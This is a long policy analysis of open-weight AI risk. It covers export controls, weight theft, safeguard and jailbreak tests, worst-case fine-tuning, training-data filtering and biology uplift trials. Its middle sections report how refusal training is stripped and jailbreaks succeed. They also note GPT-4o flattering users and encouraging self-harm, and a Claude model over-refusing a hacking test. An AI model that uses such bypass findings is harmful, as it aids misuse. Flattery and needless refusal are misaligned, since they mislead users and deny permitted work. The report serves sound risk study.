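US export rules have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could use the same chips in other countries' data centres. In January 2026 the US government relaxed part of the policy and began to review sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming they would be refused, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued guidance that exporters need a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies wherever those companies operate. Quartz (2026) reports that the guidance was prompted by the question of whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia.

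A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 to stop companies from getting around the restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the licence requirements. Suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The rule also requires licences for many chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass the chips on.

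"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 25% efficiency, that many would take about a year to repeat Kimi K2.5's final training run. The threshold is therefore low enough to hinder a developer at Moonshot's level, if officials can find out who is using which data centre.

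*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. Moonshot has an interest in sounding worried, and the rule is too new to have affected any release. But the estimate is plausible, since the company was already so short of computing power in July that it had to turn away subscribers.

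Smuggling is harder to measure. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US rules bar it from buying. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), also from CNAS, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That median is less than a tenth of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, but if one company had all 140,000 chips and each was as fast as an H100, it could complete Kimi K2.5's final run in about two days.

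Chip controls that keep Chinese developers well behind American ones may do much less to slow the spread of AI to everyone else, because that spread requires only one developer with enough chips to train a good model and the willingness to publish it.

### Training across many sites

Training usually takes place in one building because the chips have to share their adjustments to the weights after every step. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, those adjustments total 2 terabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection, which is fast for a home or office, would take about four and a half hours to send them once, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

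Researchers have reduced the amount of data that groups of chips must exchange during training. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group trains by itself for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. This cut communication about 500-fold in the original experiments. In 2024, the American start-up Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on computers spread over three continents.

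INTELLECT-1 trained on a trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, which gives 6 × 10^22 operations, about a hundredth of Kimi K2.5's figure. Two years on, the gap has probably narrowed, but a volunteer network still has to deal with slow or faulty machines and find participants with enough memory to hold their part of a large model. Companies with fast links between their data centres can do without DiLoCo. Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, across several data centres while combining the chips' adjustments at every step.

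Training across several sites makes it harder to define a data centre for export controls. The November rule adds up the computing power of "linked" sites, those that share work over a network as a single system. A developer could stay below the limit by leaving its sites unlinked, but it would then lose much of the benefit of having several.

### Leaked and stolen weights

An attacker who stole a model's weights would avoid nearly all these costs. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, listed 38 ways an attacker might get them, from bribing an employee to breaking into a supplier's systems. It judged that no developer could yet withstand attacks by the most capable states.

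The best-known leaks so far did not require such effort. Someone with approved access appears to have passed on the first LLaMA. In January 2024, a compressed copy of one of Mistral's private models appeared online, and Mistral said a customer's employee had leaked it. Both models were good but not the best of their time. The theft of a frontier model would be more serious, because the thief could use it without the developer's monitoring at a time when no open-weight model was as capable.

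Large files are easier to guard than small ones because they take longer to copy. Copying Kimi K3's weights would take about three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second and two weeks over one limited to ten megabits per second. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic, among other measures meant to stop criminals and other nonstate groups from stealing the weights of its strongest models. It did not claim that these measures would stop the most sophisticated attackers.

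Export law currently adds little protection. A January 2025 US rule would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have been exempt. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule formally removed the category for weights.

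### What it takes to run a downloaded model

Once someone has published a model's weights, memory is the main limit on who can run it. The figures below assume about half a byte per weight and exclude the memory the model needs for the text it is working on.

| Model | Number of weights | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | About 13 GB | A laptop with 16 GB of memory |
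| EXAONE 4.0 | 32 billion | 16 GB | A gaming computer |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | About 60 GB | One H100 |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | About 410 GB | Two high-memory desktop computers |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | About 600 GB | One server with eight H200s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | Twenty H100s, or one server with eight of Nvidia's newest chips |

At $40,000 each, the twenty H100s for Kimi K3 would cost $800,000 before networking. Moonshot already publishes K3 at about half a byte per weight, so there is little room to compress it further without damaging it.

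A machine that can hold a model may still run it slowly. To produce each token, it has to read from memory all the weights the model uses for that token. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion of them for any one token, or 18.5 gigabytes at half a byte each. An expensive desktop computer that reads 800 gigabytes a second can produce at most about 43 tokens a second, and a workstation that reads 100 gigabytes a second can produce about five. The workstation is good enough for drafting a letter, but a long task in which the model writes a million tokens would take it more than two days. The same task would take the desktop six or seven hours.

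Renting costs far less. Three servers with eight H100s each would hold Kimi K3 and cost $72 an hour at $3 per chip. The criminal group in Zhang's example, which has at least $50,000 to spend, could run them continuously for about four weeks. Rental prices may rise, as they did by around 30% in the first months of 2026, but that would only shorten the four weeks. The November chip rule would affect this group only if it were a company based in one of the listed countries, and even then 24 H100s are about 3% of the threshold.

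Hosted services are cheaper still for occasional use because customers pay only for the tokens they use, which let AISI run a simulated network attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro for about $1. However, the host can see what customers ask. Renting a whole machine and installing the model on it gives more privacy, since the cloud company normally knows who is paying but not what they ask the model.

The limit still applies to people who cannot risk leaving even a payment record or who have no reliable internet connection. A lone attacker working offline is limited to what a home computer can run. An armed group with a few hundred thousand dollars could buy a server with eight H100s, if it found a seller, and an ordinary diesel generator could power it because it draws only about 10 kilowatts.

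## Tests of safeguards on open-weight models

People who run a model on their own hardware escape most of its developer's safeguards. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but in tests many open-weight models refuse unreliably even before anyone alters them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data lasts longer than refusal training, but it works only for some kinds of knowledge and helps less when the user can find the missing material elsewhere.

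### What survives release

Most safeguards depend on controlling access to the model, and so does fixing a fault after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

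| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | With another company as host | On the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Stays in place | Stays in place unless the host offers an altered version | User can remove it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer runs them | Host decides | User can switch them off |
| Monitoring and account bans | Developer runs them | Host decides | None |
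| Fixes for newly found faults | Reach every user at once | Host decides when to install them | User can ignore them |
| Recall | Developer can withdraw the model | Host can stop offering it | Impossible |
| Filtered training data | Lasts | Lasts | Lasts until someone trains the missing knowledge back in |

People who have a model's weights can remove its refusal training, so developers can only hope to make that harder.

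A host can choose to restore much of the protection, but a customer it bans can try another host or download the weights. Some developers publish filters for hosts and businesses to use. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes one from Mistral, a small open-weight model called Shieldstral that checks text and images against written rules. Shieldstral can help a company prevent its chatbot from causing harm, but it won't stop people who intend harm, because they can run a model without it.

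### A benchmark for terrorist misuse

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps technology companies keep terrorists off their services, ran a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 ways of misusing AI for terrorism that the organisation has listed. Each test was a single question with no follow-up and no attempt to trick the model. The testers worded each request in three ways, stating an intention to cause harm, giving no particular purpose, or citing research as the purpose.

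The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it, so a grader who read only the opening lines would have counted 72% as refusals. About a third of all responses gave usable help with making a weapon or planning an attack, beyond what a web search would return.

Models complied with 17% of requests when the user announced a harmful intention and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher making the same technical requests. A model cannot verify that claim from one message. A company running a closed service can at least look at the customer's other requests or ask for proof of identity, but nobody does either when a model runs on a private machine.

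Refusal rates also varied by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Developers seem to have trained their models mainly on the questions they expected. Some of this compliance may be reasonable, since journalists and dissidents also need advice on avoiding surveillance, but not when the user has just announced a plan to hurt people.

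Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest in Tech Against Terrorism's tests, with MiniMax's model close behind. Tech Against Terrorism did not find that openness was the main factor separating safer models from less safe ones. The rankings are good evidence that an open-weight developer can train a model to refuse as reliably as most closed ones. They are weaker evidence about closed models as a group, because only four were tested and a single question gives monitoring or account bans no chance to work.

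Two of the 27 models were open-weight models that other people had altered to remove the safeguards. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. About 90 responses per model are enough to show that these two refused few requests, but they were chosen as a worst case, so they cannot establish how a typical altered model behaves. If every model answered the same number of questions and the overall outright refusal rate of 57% includes the altered pair, the other 25 refused outright about 61% of the time.

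*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), published in *Future Internet*, tested a larger sample of 20 altered models. The prompts asked for help with activities such as election disinformation, crime and evading regulation. Unaltered models complied with 19.2% of the prompts on average, and altered models complied with far more. Both studies found that alteration weakens safeguards, but their percentages are not comparable because their prompts asked for different things.

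By Tech Against Terrorism's own grading, 15 of the models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information, and nine gave accurate, usable detail. These counts don't distinguish models that did so once from those that did so repeatedly. To decide whether an answer went beyond public information, the organisation had software run equivalent web searches and compared the results with the model's answer, so a poor search could make a model look more useful than it was. Nobody tried to act on the answers, so the benchmark doesn't measure what a person could achieve with them.

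The ranking of individual models is also uncertain. A model that gave usable help in 30 of 90 responses could have a true rate between about 24% and 44%, a range wide enough to change much of the ranking.

Tech Against Terrorism regards all its figures as lower bounds, because real users rephrase a question or keep pressing. This argument is convincing for refusals. Long conversations also carry a risk that the pilot could not measure. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, describes it in Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). He worries less about the information altered models give than that they will cheerfully encourage a violent plan, especially if the user has no other company.

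### Refusals in hacking and biology

In government tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was also sensitive to how a user worded a request. CAISI asked the model 30 questions about hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round refusals, and kept the most effective. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

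CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks on attacking Chrome, none of which stated a malicious purpose. The model never refused, even over as many as 300 turns. A security professional might have a legitimate reason to make the same requests, so a developer that blocks them also loses some honest customers. But a criminal has no reason to state a motive, so the model's refusals on the 30 questions are less reassuring than they look.

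GLM-5.2 did worse in tests by SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk. The Next Web reports that it refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did worse on biology than on malicious hacking questions. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

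GLM-5.3 does not seem to have been much harder to misuse than the previous version. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the simulated test, and never succeeded against Claude with its safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and chose the tests. Still, the GLM-5.3 result fits what others have found in open models, including the joint British and American test in which Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting attacks.

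Safeguards on closed models also fail. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked on almost any request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can block each jailbreak once they learn of it, but a jailbreak for a downloaded model works for as long as the user keeps the file.

Most of these tests used models roughly as their developers released them, so the results are most relevant to people who use a hosted service or download a model without modifying it. CAISI describes its figures as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it tested the model only with prompts.

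### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, could become in the hands of a skilled attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialist data and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used its own training systems to produce two versions that it never released, one as capable as possible in biology and the other in hacking.

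The altered model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. In biology, it improved substantially on many tests, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it searched the web better. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 overall and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

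The extra training barely helped with hacking. The team tested this with five simulated networks and with competition puzzles in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level puzzles, the improvement was small enough to be chance. No model, including o3, got through any of the networks without hints. Removing refusals could not help because the original gpt-oss had not refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good approach too early.

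Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the puzzles. Someone privately searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but that many attempts on a live network would probably set off alarms.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group judged that even the altered versions did not reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI therefore decided that the release would add little risk.

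The comparison was stricter on gpt-oss than on the other open models because Wallace and colleagues gave the extra training only to gpt-oss. The others could probably have scored higher with the same training. However, a real attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than the team did, because the team's data on hacking was narrow, its software for running the model was simple, and it did not try putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had removed before training. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio ran some of the tests with it.

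OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss has become outdated faster than its test method. OpenAI had already treated one closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology a month before it released gpt-oss. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to ten months, some had probably reached similar general ability by mid-2026, though that does not establish their ability in biology. Kimi K3.1 Pro can now complete attacks on simulated networks with basic defences. Regulators would learn much more from a worst-case test of that model than from OpenAI's old result, but such tests require money and expertise, and they can give a developer a reason not to publish. Z.ai did not even publish a safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web.

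### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in the first stage of training, from trillions of tokens of text, and researchers have found it difficult to remove knowledge afterwards. Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Software scans the data for documents about, say, dangerous uses of viruses, and the developer deletes them before training begins. Since the model then lacks the knowledge, it cannot provide it even if someone removes its refusals.

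The best-known experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues. To filter the training data, they searched for documents containing suspicious terms, then checked those documents with a classifier, a small model trained to sort text. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. The filtered models did much worse on tests of topics related to biological threats but equally well on unrelated tests. Even after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, they had not fully caught up with the unfiltered models. The filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as earlier methods of protection did.

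Casper and colleagues note that filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Several of the same researchers worked on both papers. The larger uncertainty is whether filtering would work on frontier models, which have at least a hundred times as many weights and may be able to work out more from the fragments that a filter misses. A developer may also not find out that its filter failed until after an expensive training run.

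OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered the model's training data for hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

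These findings can be reconciled. Halving a dataset leaves many explanations of each idea, and a large model may need only a few, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a whole subject. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that filtering works best when it covers an entire field of science or engineering. It has worked poorly for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies, such as a willingness to insult people or answer harmful requests. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering helps prevent hacking, since defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge.

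Filtering also does little to stop a model from using information it receives after training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous material when it appeared in the prompt, for example because a search tool had found it. The models could still read and reason about the material, even though they lacked specific facts from training. This weakness matters in practice because web access was one of the main reasons that OpenAI's altered model improved in biology.

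Filtering a model's training data should hinder novices more than experts. A trained microbiologist may already have the right papers and want help interpreting them, and a filtered model is almost as useful for that as any other. A novice may not know what to look for or recognise a wrong answer. But filtering has this effect only if no equally capable open model has learned the same material, which no developer can ensure alone.

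### How many altered models there are

People who lack the skill to remove a model's safeguards can download a copy with them already removed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. That is equivalent to just under 2% of the text-generation models CSIS counted there in May. Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed for attacks but does not clearly ban these.

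In May 2026, Michigan Public counted over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. The July count covered several labels, so the difference between the two 2026 counts does not measure growth from May to July. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which used a different search method, found 8,608 repositories of altered models by October 2025.

None of these counts measures how many distinct models exist, because uploaders often post the same altered model in several sizes or file formats, and one popular original can have dozens of altered versions. The labels are also the uploaders' own claims. One altered GLM-5.3 that Stokel-Walker found reportedly still refused 7.5% of harmful requests. A model that refuses nothing may still be useless for a serious attack because it is small, old or damaged by the alteration.

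Counting these models also doesn't show who downloads them or why. Security researchers use them to study attacks, and police could use them to simulate a terrorist plot. Some people want pornography, and others dislike being refused. Criminals may account for a small share of downloads but most of the harm, or they may prefer ordinary chatbots because those are better and easier to use. Download figures for each model would separate the popular ones from the thousands that hardly anyone has tried, but they wouldn't show how much people use a model, since a single download can lead to one experiment or years of private use.

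## Trials with human participants and expert forecasts

A model that answers a dangerous question correctly may still be of little use to the person who asked it. To find out how much AI helps people, researchers run uplift trials, in which some participants do a task with AI and others do it without. Most of these trials concern biology. In the largest trials published in 2026, AI greatly helped novices answer difficult questions but made little difference to whether they could complete a series of laboratory procedures. The volunteers mainly used closed models from 2025 and were not trying to hurt anyone. Forecasters have tried to estimate what might happen with stronger models and real attackers, but their record on AI and biology is poor so far.

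### How an uplift trial works

In a well-designed trial, researchers randomly assign each participant to a treatment group, which can use AI, or a control group, which can't. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI. The control group keeps ordinary internet access because researchers want to measure what AI adds to a search engine. In 2023, Emily Soice and colleagues ran a classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists biological information with peaceful and harmful uses. The exercise had no control group, so nobody could tell whether the class would have found the same information online without chatbots.

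Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a harmless stand-in, such as growing cells, or ask for a written plan that nobody will carry out. Graders then score the results, ideally without knowing who used AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word suggests that AI always helps, while a trial can also find that AI made no difference or made people perform worse.

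Two early trials, both published in January 2024, found little benefit. RAND had 15 small teams plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model from summer 2023. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64), according to Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. A p-value of 0.64 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 64% of the time.

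OpenAI asked 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students about the stages of creating a biological threat, and gave half of each group GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither increase was statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

### Large gains on difficult questions

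Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI developers, worked with SecureBio on a longer study using newer models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest task. Those with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

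AI slightly more than tripled the novices' accuracy, from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one.

These are some of the average scores, in per cent:

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
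|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| A DNA design task on a computer | 16.7 | 77.8 | |
| A long virology design task | 58.2 | 53.4 | |

Every participant in the long virology task received the main scientific paper on the subject. AI users did no better than the control group on this task, perhaps because much of AI's value in the other tasks came from finding the right information.

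The figures for the first two tests come from only ten people, with backgrounds in subjects such as film and English literature. Each answered many questions, switching between AI and the internet alone from one task to the next. This controls for differences in individual ability, but ten people can't represent novices in general. For the coding tasks, the researchers randomly assigned each of the other 47 participants, who had technical backgrounds, to a single condition.

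The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3%, compared with 49.2% for a model alone. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Novices could therefore gain more as they learn when to trust AI, even if the models stop improving.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly reduced misuse. The figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because participants may not have mentioned every refusal, and because the virology troubleshooting test excludes explicitly hazardous material, so there was little reason for a good safeguard to block its questions.

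### Amazon's trial of attack plans

Gupta and colleagues, several of them at Amazon, ran a much larger trial of a frontier model before its release. The 527 participants had at most some undergraduate training in the relevant science. They wrote plans for attacks using chemical, biological or radiological materials, or for smuggling nuclear material. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, each participant played a lone attacker with $7,500.

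One group used the model from the start and another used only the internet. A third group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. The researchers balanced the groups by experience with language models, but the paper doesn't state that they assigned people at random. Experts scored each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model.

Amazon counted a benefit as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one. Only the benefit to radiological plans met this standard. Biological plans benefited least, and the more sceptical of the two expert panels gave those written with AI an average 7% chance of leading to the release of a weapon.

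The standard is demanding. In the chemical scenario, the model helped people improve the practical, non-scientific side of an existing plan, which would still benefit an attacker, but Amazon did not count this help as material. The paper mostly reports whether results crossed its thresholds, so the size of each effect is harder to judge than in a trial that gives a confidence interval.

After the trial, Amazon trained the model further and updated the filter that screens its requests and answers. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The second result is weak evidence of how the model would perform if it were released openly, without the filter.

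### Small gains in the laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI helps people do hands-on laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, it gave 153 novices five tasks, as reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques.

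The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received a goal for each task but no instructions. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the control group's, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

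So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, but it found signs of a modest benefit in the separate tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells, compared with 55.3% in the control group, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps in the four tasks after the basic pipetting exercise, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

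Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is weaker evidence than the main result because they chose the analysis after the trial and the interval includes 1, which would mean no benefit. But it makes a very large average benefit from the models of that summer unlikely.

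### Why the results differ

The two studies used many of the same models, so the age of the models can't explain why novices gained so much on questions and so little in the laboratory. The tasks and the participants' lack of experience are better explanations.

Laboratory work takes hands-on skill, such as keeping a sample free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Video may teach this better than text, since both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. AI users could upload photographs of their work and ask what had gone wrong, but 40% never did.

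Novices also struggled to recognise bad advice. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for assembling DNA. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control group but asked for the right ones no more often. A wrong answer loses one mark on a written test but can waste days in a laboratory before anyone notices. The AI users became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

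The eight-week limit probably hid some of the benefit, since more people in the AI group were partway through a task when the trial ended. But Active Site also made the work easier by providing the laboratory, equipment and materials, and by not requiring participants to link the tasks into one continuous process. A real attacker would have to obtain everything without attracting attention, and advice from a chatbot can't replace a missing machine or ingredient.

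The lack of hands-on skill, however, was a bigger barrier for some procedures than for others. More than half of the participants who had only the internet taught themselves to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. People who claim that the difficulty of practical biology protects against novices therefore need to specify which procedure they mean.

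### Determined groups and newer models

Participants in these trials worked for hourly pay, and those at Active Site had to work alone and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. A terrorist group could spend years on a project, recruit a biologist and divide the work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that organised groups can turn better information into practical ability by pooling skills and equipment, while lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting. It recommends measuring uplift separately for different kinds of user.

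Organisation and money do not guarantee success, though. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and plenty of money, yet its sarin attack in Tokyo killed only 13 people, as the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes. AI might have helped the sect fix its technical mistakes, but trials with novices cannot establish that.

Trials also measure averages, while the danger may come from a few unusually able people. Suppose AI raised the chance of completing a dangerous project from one in 1,000 to one in 100. That increase would matter a great deal if thousands of people tried, but a trial with 77 people in each group would produce, on average, less than one success in either group.

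None of the three large 2026 trials gives direct evidence about open-weight models. Active Site used only closed models, the main models in the Scale AI study were also closed, and Amazon tested its own unreleased model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-participant trial that compared Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with Kimi K3. The comparison can help estimate the marginal risk of releasing Beam when K3 is already available, but it can't show whether either model helps more than a search engine.

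Still, the trials with closed models can help estimate what open ones can do. Kimi K2.6 roughly matched GPT-5, one of the models in Active Site's trial, so by spring 2026 novices could probably have made the same gains with downloaded models as they did with closed ones in mid-2025. Biology scores are consistent with this estimate. The 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI tested scored between 48% and 61% on the pathogen questions, while the closed models in the Scale AI study averaged 41% on an earlier set. Many of the errors that held novices back in the laboratory may have become rarer since, but it would take another trial to find out how much that matters.

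Human trials of hacking are less developed. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity? (2026)* followed one novice for almost a year and compared the novice's results with those of 29 people who had entered a hacking competition the year before. With only one participant, nobody can separate the effect of the AI from that person's talent and effort. Human trials are also less necessary for hacking than for biology, because a model can carry out much of an attack itself. Kimi K3.1 Pro's performance on simulated networks is fairly direct evidence of what it could do for a novice who knows how to start it.

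### Forecasts of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people who had done unusually well in forecasting tournaments) about how better models might affect the risk of biological attacks. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

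The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% for the year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if, by early 2026, AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Superforecasters gave similar answers. If the annual risk stayed constant for a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 already matched the best team when the institute and SecureBio tested it in April 2025, a few months after the survey.

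When the experts gave the 1.5% figure, they were imagining a world in which AI had improved much faster than they expected, and they may have assumed that other dangerous abilities would arrive with it. The figure therefore can't be treated as their current estimate of the risk. Some might raise their estimate on learning that o3 had passed the test so soon, while others might decide that the test was a poor sign of danger. Active Site's participants had access to o3, and very few completed the central tasks.

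The median expert in the survey put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if governments required companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders, and developers had to keep frontier models closed and protect them against jailbreaks.

This result suggests that experts think safeguards could work, but it is weak evidence for closing models in particular. The survey combined closed weights with protection against jailbreaks, so it didn't measure how much either would contribute alone. DNA screening might also account for much of the reduction, and it would still work against someone using a downloaded model.

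### Wider forecasts of harm

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035, which implies a probability of about 31% by then.

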